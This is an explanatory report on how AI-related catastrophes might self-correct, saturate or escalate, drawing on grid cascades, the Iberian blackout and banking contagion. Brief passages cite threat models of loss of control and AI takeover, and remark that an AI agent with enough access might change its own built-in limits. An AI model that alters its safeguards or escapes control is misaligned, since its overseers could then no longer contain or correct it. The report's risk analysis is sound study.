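# Which AI-caused catastrophes would limit themselves and which would escalate

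## What does it mean for a catastrophe to limit itself or to escalate?

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a threat model is a specific account of how AI could cause great harm, from the first cause to the final damage. Researchers have written threat models for attacks on computer networks, engineered diseases, wars, AI systems that escape their operators' control, and a slow loss of human influence over society. These threats begin in very different ways, and they also differ in whether the damage would stop, what would stop it, and how long people would have to act.

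Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake (a realistic fake video made with AI) spread the false news that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. People reported the video and it was removed (World Internet Conference, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026). Electricity and internet failures can instead escalate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a power cut that causes an internet outage, which then causes further power cuts.

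Harm is self-correcting when it prompts people or systems to act in ways that stop it, as the Irish video did. It escalates when each loss makes further losses larger or more likely, as in the linked outages. Saturating harm falls between the two. It stops growing because it runs out of targets, fuel or contacts, whether or not anyone responds, as a fire does once it has burned every tree on an island.

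These names describe how the harm's growth changes, not how large the harm is, and the island still lost its trees. An event can also switch from one pattern to the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one very large sell order and the automated selling that followed cut US share values by almost $1 trillion. Prices then rebounded, and the whole event took less than half an hour. In the other direction, a disaster that emergency services would normally contain can escalate if it disables those services.

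### Feedback and the reproduction number

A process has feedback when its results affect the process itself. Reinforcing feedback pushes the process further in the direction it was already going, as when people see a queue outside a bank and hurry to withdraw their own savings. Damping feedback pushes against the change, as a thermostat does. Damping can also happen without anyone intending it, as when growth slows because the process is running out of targets.

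Kolt and colleagues find reinforcing loops in many uses of AI. Algorithms that predict house prices influence what buyers pay, and those prices feed the next predictions. Models learn from text that earlier models wrote, so errors can compound from one generation to the next. Kolt and colleagues argue more broadly that AI systems and their surroundings behave like other complex systems, in which many parts interact and the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. Such systems are prone to cascades, in which one failure causes another, and to rare but very large losses.

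That is a reason to look for runaway harm, but it doesn't show that any particular harm would run away. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a dangerous loop in which a communications failure hampers emergency coordination, which delays repairs and so prolongs the failure. But they add that feedback can also damp a disruption, and that even a reinforcing loop can stay within bounds. Anyone who predicts runaway harm therefore has to show which direction the feedback runs in that system and how strong it is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI that speeds up AI research, where feedback is common but acceleration sustains itself only under stricter conditions.

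The reproduction number, R, measures the strength of a loop as the average number of new failures, or infections, that each one causes. If R is 0.5, ten failures cause five more, those cause two or three, and the chain dies out after about 20 in all. For any R below 1, each initial failure leads on average to 1/(1 − R) failures in total, counting itself. That comes to 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99, so a small rise in R adds far more failures when R is close to 1 than when it is far below. A reinforcing loop with R below 1 is bounded, which means that it makes matters worse, perhaps much worse, but eventually ends. When R is above 1, the chain can grow without limit until something changes.

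The table follows ten initial failures through successive rounds, where each round consists of the failures that the previous round caused. R starts at 2 in every row and stays at 2 in the escalating row. The saturating row has only 1,000 targets, and failures strike at random, so more and more of them hit targets that have already failed. In the self-correcting row, people react after round 3 and cut R to 0.5.

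| Total failures after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 | 310 | 630 | 1,270 | 5,110 | 20,470 |
| Saturating | 10 | 30 | 67 | 134 | 243 | 391 | 547 | 740 | 790 |
| Self-correcting | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 | 190 | 210 | 220 | 228 | 229 |

The escalating row shows exponential growth, with each round twice the size of the last. The saturating row follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. The three rows are nearly the same for the first few rounds, so someone who sees only the early numbers cannot tell which pattern is under way. That depends on how many targets exist and whether anyone is about to react, and neither appears in those numbers.

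The saturating harm stops after about 800 of the 1,000 targets have failed. R falls below 1 once half the targets have failed, but by then so many failures are in progress that roughly 300 more follow. If the targets were a country's hospitals, four in five would be out of action even though the harm had limited itself.

The self-correcting harm ends at about 230 failures. If people had reacted one round later, the total would have been about 470. Delay also matters in more realistic models. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an epidemic that begins with 100 exposed people, where restrictions tighten and loosen in response to case counts. When the counts arrive after 2 days instead of 14, total cases fall by 80% and the average severity of the restrictions falls by 6.7%. A long delay limits how forcefully a government can react,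 since a strong reaction to two-week-old figures is likely to overshoot.

### How much time a warning leaves

The response window is the time between the first usable warning and the point after which the harm cannot be undone. For harm that doubles at a steady pace, a short calculation gives its length. Let w be the level of harm at the warning, L the level beyond which no repair is possible, and d the doubling time. The harm has to double log₂(L/w) times to get from w to L, so the window is

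W = d × log₂(L/w).

Suppose the warning comes when the harm is at a thousandth of the irreversible level. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so about ten doublings remain. That gives people about ten days if the harm doubles every day, or about ten hours if it doubles every hour.

Halving the growth rate lengthens the window more than making the alarm ten times more sensitive. An alarm that sensitive, which goes off at a ten-thousandth of the irreversible level, adds only log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings and extends the window from ten days to a little over thirteen. Halving the growth rate extends it to twenty days, because doubling time equals (ln 2)/r for a constant growth rate r. This formula appears in *Early centralized isolation strategy for all confirmed cases of COVID-19*, a comparison of countries' isolation policies. To gain as much from the alarm alone, engineers would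 have to make it a thousand times more sensitive, and it would then probably go off for many things that are not disasters.

People have to detect the harm, decide what to do and act early enough for the action to take effect before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose the harm doubles daily and will become irreversible in ten days. If experts need two days to confirm the warning, officials need four to agree on a measure, and the measure needs five to work, the response takes eleven days. Each step seems prompt, but by then the harm has reached twice the irreversible level. Epidemiologists know this problem well. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) subtitled their paper *Challenges in control of COVID-19* "short doubling time and long delay to effect ...".

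Existing rules for reporting AI incidents set deadlines in days. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for developers of the most capable AI models. Developers who sign it promise to send the authorities a first report within two days if their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. If harm doubles daily, a five-day deadline uses up half of a ten-day window. If it doubles hourly, the window shrinks to ten hours, and even a report due in two days can arrive 38 hours after it closes. The deadlines apply only to reports, and developers can act sooner, but in a fast-moving incident the authorities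 may learn of it too late to help.

Collecting better evidence leaves less time to intervene. Kolt and colleagues point out that the case for a strong intervention can therefore weaken as knowledge improves. Lockdowns and border closures, for example, do the most good early in an epidemic, when governments know least about it. They achieve less once the disease has spread beyond containment, even though governments have better information by then.

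Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important changes in deployed AI with the time people need to assess each change and respond. If the changes come faster than the responses, safeguards may fall behind. But speed alone does not determine whether protection will fail, because existing limits may already cover the new behaviour, and a developer can hold back deployment until further controls are ready. The same reasoning favours circuit breakers, which are rules or devices that automatically halt a process when it passes a set limit. People decide in advance when the process should stop, so they don't have to make that decision while it is running.

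The formula assumes that the harm doubles at a steady rate. If the doublings come faster as the harm grows, the real window is shorter than W. If targets begin to run out, the window is longer, and if they run out before the harm reaches L, the point of no return never comes.

### What existing classifications of AI risk leave open

Most classifications sort AI risks by cause, by the actor responsible or by the field in which the harm occurs. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them both by origin and by area of harm. Origin covers whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after the system goes into use. The seven areas of harm include privacy, misinformation and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into malicious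 use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Code of Practice names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Such lists help to assign responsibility, but they are a poor guide to which harms will grow, because one category can include both harms that spread and harms that don't. Chin illustrates the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category with the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Anthrax very rarely passes from person to person, so the harm was limited to people exposed to the spores. A contagious virus belongs in the same category, but each person it infects can infect others.

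Chin's own scheme goes further than most by rating six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, one of which is whether the path to harm is linear or involves feedback, cascades and unforeseen interactions. It classes biological and similar attacks, cyberattacks and a sudden AI takeover as linear, and gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as non-linear. "Linear" is a reasonable description of how an attacker gets from a capable model to a released weapon. But it doesn't cover whether the damage multiplies after the release, and the three "linear" risks differ greatly in that respect.

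Harms with different causes can also develop in the same way. A program that copies itself from machine to machine gives defenders the same number of hours to stop it whether a criminal released it or an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps) launched it by mistake.

Harms that arise between systems get little attention in these schemes. Only 7% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another. About a fifth of the risks they coded did not fit "human" or "AI" as the cause, because the source was vague or the harm came from humans and AI interacting. They note that the frameworks rarely explain how such interactions work.

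Some schemes do cover part of how a catastrophe develops. The Code lists speed, chain reactions and irreversibility among the traits that help identify a risk as systemic, though it still divides the four risks it names by field. The World Internet Conference sorts civilian risks by urgency, which includes the speed of spread and the time available to intervene, and by potential consequences, which include reversibility, but it sets no numerical thresholds for either. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, covers extinction risks of every kind. It divides a catastrophe into how it starts, how it reaches global scale and how it reaches everyone, and matches these phases to three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience.

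Sorting catastrophes by their dynamics helps show where to invest in defenses. Where harm corrects itself, the useful investment is in noticing it sooner. Where it saturates, the number of exposed targets determines the damage, so reducing that number helps even if every alarm fails. Where it escalates fast, spending on alarms gains little time, while slowing the growth or preventing the start gains much more.

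### Five tests

Early figures look the same in all three patterns, so a judgement about a threat has to rest on other facts, which we can find by asking five questions.

1. **Does the harm feed itself?** An answer has to name the loop and give some idea of its strength. It is not enough that systems depend on one another. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss computer models in which linked networks collapse more easily than separate ones, and they insist that applying the result to real infrastructure takes evidence about actual dependencies and protective measures.

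2. **What would exhaust it?** The answer depends on how many targets exist and how much they have in common. A common fault, a flaw that many systems share, makes them fail together and not one by one. AI is prone to this because many products are adaptations of a few large models, and a defect in one such model, as Kolt and colleagues warn, can reach every product built on it. The comparison that matters is between the ceiling and the point of no return. A harm that runs out of targets well below that point leaves something to rebuild from. A harm with a higher ceiling saturates too late to help.

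3. **Who would notice, and could they name the cause?** A false report that a candidate has withdrawn is easy to check, and the candidate has every reason to object. Other harms are visible and still hard to attribute. Employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, the World Internet Conference reports from Bank of Korea research, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Even so, the research could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. Vague concepts add to the difficulty. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, argue that without a clear definition of "loss of control", people may miss early warning shots, meaning alarming events short of the worst case that could move them to prevent it. They may also raise false alarms that breed scepticism.

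4. **Does it damage the ability to respond?** A society can keep its equipment, experts and knowledge and still lose the ability to bring them to where they are needed, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe. Communication, clear authority and reliable information hold a response together, and some threats strike at exactly these. The arithmetic of the reproduction number shows the stakes. If responders hold R at 0.8, each initial failure leads to five in all. If the harm disrupts their work enough to raise R to 1.1, the chain no longer has to end.

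5. **Can it be undone?** Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by persistence, which means how difficult the harm is to interrupt. They distinguish deviations that are fairly easy to contain, bounded losses of control that people can contain at great cost, and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as harm can be. Sienicki and Sienicki write the role of recovery as an equation. The probability of a permanent disaster for humanity is p(1 − Q) + g, where p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss if one happens, and g is the probability of permanent loss without any such catastrophe. With a purely illustrative p of 10% and Q of 95%, the first part comes to 0.5%, and halving p or halving the chance of failed recovery lowers it equally. Neither step touches g, which covers slow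 damage that passes the point of repair without a crisis.

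## When do failures in power grids stop, and when do they spread?

Power grids offer unusually good evidence on how failures spread. Utilities record when each line goes out of service, engineers know the physical laws that govern how power flows, and investigators can reconstruct a large blackout second by second. Researchers can therefore estimate the reproduction number from records instead of assuming it.

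### How one failed line overloads others

A transmission grid is a mesh of high-voltage lines that connect power stations to the places that use their power. Electricity flows along every available path, with more of it on the paths that have the least resistance. When a line goes out of service, its power shifts almost instantly to the remaining paths, and some of those lines may become overloaded.

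An overloaded line usually takes a while to fail. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai*, describe how the metal heats up and expands until the line touches the ground or a tree. The current in it then jumps, the line breaks, and its load moves to other lines. But a failure elsewhere can draw current away from an overheating line, which then cools and survives. Operators guard against spreading failures with the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep running safely after the loss of any single line, but not after the loss of two at once.

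The simplest model of a cascade, a branching process, ignores how the grid is connected. Each failure causes a random number of failures in the next round. The average of that number, λ, is the reproduction number, so when it is below 1, one initial failure again leads on average to 1/(1 − λ) failures in all. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) argues that such a simple model is practical because it has few parameters and so needs much less data than a detailed simulation.

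Outcomes vary widely around the average. Kornbluth and colleagues ran branching processes with values of λ from 0.9 to 1.1. When λ was below 1, very large cascades were extremely rare. At exactly 1, cascades came in all sizes, up to the limit set by the network. Above 1, almost all cascades either died out early or took out a large share of the system.

### What one utility's records show

*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,942 automatic outages from 14 years of a North American utility's records, excluding planned ones. Outages less than an hour apart counted as one cascade, and within a cascade a gap of more than a minute started a new generation. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84% did not spread beyond the first generation.

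The totals give a rough estimate of λ. The 6,687 cascades contained 10,942 outages, an average of 1.64 each, and 1/(1 − λ) equals 1.64 when λ is about 0.39. This estimate assumes that λ is constant, that every cascade began with a single outage, and that earlier outages caused all the later ones. The last two assumptions exaggerate the spread, so 0.39 is a maximum if λ is constant. Some cascades began with several lines failing within the same minute, and first generations contained 7,911 outages in all, leaving 3,031 later ones. Dividing these by all 10,942 outages, since any outage could have caused others, gives 0.28, the average that Dobson and colleagues report.

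Dobson and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the outages after the first in each cascade were unrelated to the earlier ones. When they gave every outage a random time and applied the same grouping rule, the average fell to 0.08. Most of the measured spread is therefore not coincidence, although some of it comes from a shared cause, such as a storm, rather than from one line overloading another.

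The assumption of a constant λ fails. Dividing each generation by the one before shows the ratio climbing:

| Generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | 7,911 | 1,347 | 497 | 272 | 170 | 114 |
| Ratio to the generation before | – | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

A cascade that has already lasted several generations is much more likely to continue than a fresh outage is to spread. Each failure may weaken the grid, or the long cascades may be the ones that began in bad conditions, when λ was already high. The counts are consistent with both explanations. Either way, an operator who sees a third generation has more reason to worry than the average of 0.28 suggests.

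Cascades also spread to distant parts of the grid. In 60% of cases, the next generation of outages affected lines that were neither the same as the previous ones nor their neighbours. Half of all steps from one generation to the next, including repeat outages, covered more than 100 miles. Isolating the area around the first failure would therefore often miss the next one. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) finds that outages from fast protective switching are more local and form small connected groups.

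### Spare capacity and the latent period

Large blackouts are too rare for one utility to learn much about them from its own records, so researchers simulate them. In *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies*, Spiewak, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) modeled the western US grid with 13,135 nodes and 17,544 lines. They removed one line, recalculated the current in all the others, removed every line above its limit, and repeated this until no line was overloaded. Whenever the grid split into islands, they reduced supply or demand in each island until the two matched.

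The most important setting was tolerance, the ratio of the load a line can carry to its normal load. A line with a tolerance of 1.5 can carry 50% more than usual. Spiewak and colleagues define a large blackout as the loss of more than a fifth of the power that customers had been using. Losing one line almost never caused a large blackout when tolerance was 2 or more, but often did when it was between 1 and 2. When the first line to fail was among the most heavily loaded tenth, the grid collapsed every time if tolerance was below 1.3, and could still collapse at 1.9. Protecting the most important lines from failing reduced the risk as much as adding capacity to every line.

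The grid lost either less than 10% of its load or more than 20%, and rarely an amount in between. Large blackouts ended when the grid had broken into small islands with no connections left to carry the overload further, which is an example of what this report calls saturation.

A latent period preceded each large blackout. During it, few lines failed, the damage stayed near the first line, and customers still received at least 95% of their power. The blackout then spread across the whole grid, affecting places far from the first failure about as badly as those next to it. More spare capacity made a collapse less likely and lengthened the latent period linearly, leaving more time to stop one. Spiewak and colleagues conclude that operators could prevent most large blackouts by acting during this period. However, they did not simulate any such action, and cascades that would stop by themselves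 looked much the same in their early steps as those that would not.

The simplified model leaves out voltage and operators and doesn't apply the N−1 rule. It counts time in rounds of failure, so it doesn't give the latent period's length in minutes. It also removes all overloaded lines at once, which affects the size of blackouts. When Kornbluth and colleagues applied the N−1 rule to a similar model and removed only the worst-overloaded line at each step, the largest blackouts typically took out about 6% of lines, against 40% when all the overloaded lines failed together. With lines removed one at a time, blackouts still fell into two groups, small and large.

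### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations rely on communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity from the power stations. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied this kind of mutual dependence using percolation theory, the mathematics of how well a network holds together as it loses parts. They paired each node in one large random network with a node in another. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

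Suppose some power stations fail. The communication nodes paired with them also fail, which cuts other communication nodes off from the main cluster. Those nodes then fail along with their paired power stations, and failures keep spreading back and forth between the two networks until no more nodes fail or none are left.

With an average of k connections per node, a single random network falls apart when the share of nodes that survive the initial damage drops below 1/k. For a pair of such networks, Buldyrev and colleagues put the threshold at 2.4554/k. Their abstract gives 2.445, but solving their equation again confirms 2.4554. If k is 4, the single network holds out until it has lost 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses after losing 38.6%. Their equations also give the share of nodes still working at other levels of damage:

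| Nodes removed at the start | 20% | 30% | 38% | 39% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still working, single network | 76% | 65% | 55% | 54% | 26% | 0% |
| Still working, each of two dependent networks | 71% | 56% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually as damage increases. The pair does only slightly worse at first, but at the threshold the share still working falls from about 31% to zero. Someone who tracked the pair up to 30% damage would have little reason to expect it to collapse by 40%.

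Near the threshold, the collapse goes through a long phase in which each round of failures is about as large as the last. In *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2018) tracked the branching factor, which is the size of each round of failures divided by the size of the one before. It began below 1 because both networks were still well connected. As failures thinned the networks out, it rose to about 1 and stayed there for many rounds, while the main cluster shrank very slowly. The failures could die out by chance at this stage. If they did not, the factor rose above 1 and both networks failed completely. At the threshold, the number of rounds grows with the cube root of the network's size, so a network eight times larger takes about twice as many.

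Interdependent networks fail less abruptly when more of their nodes can work independently. A later review with the same title, by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), compares pairs of networks in which 80% of nodes depend on the other network with pairs in which only 10% do. The pairs with 80% dependence collapse suddenly, while those with 10% decline gradually, much like a single network. A communication server with an emergency generator can run without the power grid, so backup power helps the whole system as well as the server's own users.

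Havlin and colleagues attribute Italy's nationwide blackout of September 2003 to the coupling of its power and communications networks. They illustrate this by running their model on a map of the two networks, with each server drawing power from the nearest station. The result is a possible cascade, not a record of the actual one. Real utilities may have backup supplies and manual controls that this pairing rule leaves out. The 38.6% figure is therefore not an estimate for any actual grid, but the model shows how mutual dependence can make gradual damage end in sudden collapse.

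### Do grids drive themselves towards the critical point?

Some researchers think that grids drift towards λ = 1 without anyone intending it, a process physicists call self-organised criticality. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system* (2020) explains this drift as a balance between two slow forces. Growing demand uses up spare capacity and makes blackouts more likely, and engineers respond to blackouts by strengthening the grid. Each upgrade works until demand catches up, so the grid stays close to the point where cascades can grow very large.

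Kornbluth and colleagues say it is not clear how this process works, and they suggest a more ordinary reason. Companies want to avoid the catastrophic blackouts that become possible when λ exceeds 1, but capacity is expensive, so they keep λ just below 1.

The main evidence is the distribution of blackout sizes, which follows a power law in many records. The chance of a blackout larger than x is then proportional to 1/xᵃ for some exponent a. A branching process at the critical point gives an exponent of one half, so a blackout ten times larger would be only about three times rarer.

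*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) instead attributes the power law in blackout sizes to the power law in city populations, since a blackout that cuts off a larger city affects more customers. In US data, the exponents for city populations and for the number of customers affected by blackouts were very similar. Both were above 1, so a blackout ten times larger is at least ten times rarer, which counts against the critical branching process as an explanation of these data.

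Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to traffic and other flow networks in *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, large disruptions follow a power law because demand on the network does. They also say that researchers have not agreed on whether existing general models explain the pattern. The simulations of Kornbluth and colleagues add to the doubt, since they produced power laws when lines had plenty of spare capacity but two separate groups of outcomes when lines had less.

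Several mechanisms can produce a power law, so finding one does not show that a grid has driven itself to the critical point. Dobson and colleagues' average of 0.28 is well below 1, although the ratios in later generations come closer. Counting failed lines is also different from counting customers without power.

The effect of adding capacity to a grid depends on why blackout sizes follow a power law. If grids organise themselves towards criticality, new capacity lowers the risk only until demand grows to use it. If blackout sizes instead reflect the sizes of cities, new capacity can make large blackouts permanently rarer, but it generally leaves the power law's exponent unchanged, so the ratio of smaller blackouts to ones ten times larger stays the same.

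### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a preliminary chronology (2025) and then a more detailed account, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). All times are local.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:07 | Power and frequency swing back and forth across the continental grid |
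| 12:19–12:21 | A second period of swings |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian system collapses completely |
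| 12:44 | The first line from France is live again |
| 00:22 next day | Portugal's transmission grid is back |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is back |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first loss in Granada, but Spain's transmission grid took about fifteen and a half hours to recover. By 07:00, the grid was meeting 99.95% of demand again, according to its operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

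Recovery was slow partly because most power stations need electricity from outside to start up. Some hydroelectric plants in Spain could start without it. Portugal had two stations that could, but both failed at first and started only at 16:11 and 17:26. Operators then had to build up small, separate working sections of the grid and join them together.

The cascade was the first in Europe to spread through excessive voltage instead of the usual overloaded lines. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. When a generator disconnected, the grid lost that absorption and the voltage rose. Protective relays then disconnected other generators to save them from damage, which raised the voltage further and helped to spread the failure. The investigators found that many of these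 relays had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. A model that leaves out voltage, like the one of the western US, could not have simulated this blackout.

Automatic protection for the whole system did not help either, because a safeguard, electrical or not, works only against the kinds of failure its designers foresaw. Both countries had defence plans that cut off some customers when generation runs short, and these activated as designed. But cutting off customers could not stop a cascade of excess voltage, and it tends to raise voltage further because it leaves lines lightly loaded. Spain also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

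The swings began half an hour before the collapse, but they were a different problem. Spanish operators damped them by reducing exports to France and connecting 11 extra lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that connecting the lines also worsened the excess voltage. ENTSO-E reports that voltage stayed within its permitted range after these measures, and that the swings had stopped before the collapse began. The operators then had only 19 seconds between the first loss of generation and the second, and one second between the second and the third.

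The investigators blame a combination of factors, although politicians and commentators argued over Spain's reliance on renewable energy (Euronews, 2026). Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants failed to provide the voltage support expected of them. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected.

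Much of this could have been calculated beforehand. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) presents a method that tests whether the next switching action or loss of a generator would push voltage past the relays' limits before other controls could respond. In simulations, including one that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian collapse, the method flagged every event that disconnected further generators within the relays' response time.

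Outside the peninsula, the blackout affected only a small part of France, and only briefly. Relays cut the alternating-current lines at the French border once the two sides fell out of step. The rest of Europe was undisturbed, but the cascade had already reached the whole peninsula.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers can check a grid for dangerous failures because they know its physics. They can remove each line from a model of the grid and calculate where its current would go. No comparable equations predict how an AI agent will respond to a faulty message from another agent, so nobody can check a network of agents with similar confidence. Spare capacity is also harder to define for a system that writes code or gives advice than for a power line.

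Relays throughout a power grid act automatically within a fraction of a second. They worsened the collapse inside Spain but kept it from spreading to the rest of Europe. AI agents have equivalent limits only where developers have built them in, and an agent with the right access may be able to change them.

Grid cascades also have no adversary steering them. Dobson and colleagues include malicious attacks among the possible causes of a first outage, but the flow of current determines how the cascade then spreads. An attacker, unlike a storm, can look for the line whose loss would do the most harm and change approach when operators respond. Spiewak and colleagues found that a grid needs more spare capacity to survive the loss of a heavily loaded line than of a lightly loaded one. A value of λ from ordinary accidents would therefore probably understate the danger from a deliberate attack.

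Power lines fail one after another because each passes its load to the next. AI systems with a common fault could fail together without passing any load to each other, and λ would not capture that. In financial markets, the parts that fail are people and firms, and they can make a cascade worse just by expecting one.

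## What do financial crashes show about panic, pauses and recovery?

Unlike a power failure, a financial crash can start simply because investors expect one, since anyone who thinks others are about to sell has a reason to sell first. But losses also pass between financial firms when nobody panics, through unpaid debts and falling prices.

### Unpaid debts and forced sales

A bank becomes insolvent when its losses exceed its capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose some or all of what they lent. Any lender whose loss exceeds its own capital also fails, and its lenders then take losses. Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, point out that this kind of contagion tends to weaken as it spreads, because a failed bank's lenders share the loss. If it had ten lenders, each takes only about a tenth.

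Forced sales are the other route, and Haldane and May think they almost surely matter more. A firm that has to sell assets in a hurry lowers the price of those assets for everyone else who holds them, including firms that have never dealt with it. The effect gets stronger as more firms fail.

A fund might own assets worth 100, having borrowed 90 to buy them. Its equity, the part that belongs to its investors, is 10, and its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is also 10. If the assets lose 1% of their value, equity falls to 9 and leverage rises to 11. To bring leverage back to 10, the fund can keep only 90 of its remaining 99 in assets, so it must sell 9. The loop fades if that sale lowers the price by less than 1%, because the second fall is then smaller than the first, and escalates if the sale lowers the price by more than 1%.

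The table compares a deep market, where selling 9 lowers the price by 0.5%, with a thin one, where the same sale lowers it by 1.5%. Later sales move the price in proportion to their size. The totals include the small falls after the seventh.

| Fall in price (%) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep market | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
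| Thin market | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 11.4 |

Even in the thin market, prices eventually stop falling because the fund runs out of things to sell. By then its assets have shrunk from 100 to about 27. Many such funds together have much more to sell, and one fund's sales can force the next to start selling.

Borrowing less weakens the loop. For every 1% fall in price, a fund has to sell a percentage of its assets equal to its leverage minus one. That is 9% at a leverage of 10, but only 4% at a leverage of 5.

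### Why dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Links between banks can limit contagion by sharing losses among lenders, but they can make it worse when the shock is large. In the model in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015), a network where every bank borrows equally from all the others is the least prone to contagion when shocks are small. When shocks are large, it becomes one of the most fragile, and networks made of weakly connected groups do better.

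An invented example shows the reversal. Ten banks each have capital of 6 and owe 20 to other banks, and a failed bank repays none of this debt. In the dense system, each bank borrows equally from the other nine. In the grouped system, the banks form two groups of five and lend only within their own group.

| Banks that fail at the start | Total failures, dense system | Total failures, two groups |
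|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 or 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 or 6 |

Where the table gives two figures, the result depends on whether the first banks to fail are in the same group. After two failures in the dense system, each surviving bank has lost 4.4, which its capital covers. A third failure raises that loss to 6.7, and the seven remaining banks all fail at once.

Both halves of the result depend on how much spare capital the healthy banks have. Dense links let all of that capital help absorb the loss, but if the loss is larger than the capital, the same links pass every bank more than it can absorb. In the grouped system, depositors and other outside creditors of the failed group take more of the losses, which protects the other group.

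As with the paired networks in the previous section, the first failures give regulators little warning of the collapse. Standard measures of which bank is most central may not help them either. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in a large shock, the danger to each bank depends on its "harmonic distance" from the bank in distress, which reflects the whole pattern of debts among banks.

Their main results assume that all banks have equal claims and liabilities. Real banking networks have a few very large banks, each linked to many small ones. Haldane and May note that this pattern can make a network more robust to random losses, but that in epidemics it maximises the number of people infected.

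### The case for variety and separation

Haldane, a Bank of England official, and May, an ecologist, started from food webs. Ecologists once believed that more links between species made an ecosystem more stable. In models of randomly assembled ecosystems, however, more links made the system less stable. It changed sharply from stable to unstable once mα² exceeded 1, where m is the average number of links per species and α is their average strength. At an average strength of 0.5, the limit is an average of four links per species.

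Haldane and May apply similar reasoning to banks that all hold the same investments. Suppose there are five banks and five kinds of asset, and each asset has a 1% chance of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each bank has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. If every bank holds an equal mix of all five assets, their formula puts the chance of failure at about 26 in ten billion, but all five banks fail together. Diversifying this way makes each bank far safer but makes the collapse of the whole system 26 times more likely.

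Both chances of collapse are negligible because the example assumes that the assets fall independently. In a crisis they tend to fall together, so we can infer little about real banks from the factor of 26. But even with real banks, a regulator who checks them one at a time would approve of the change that made total collapse more likely.

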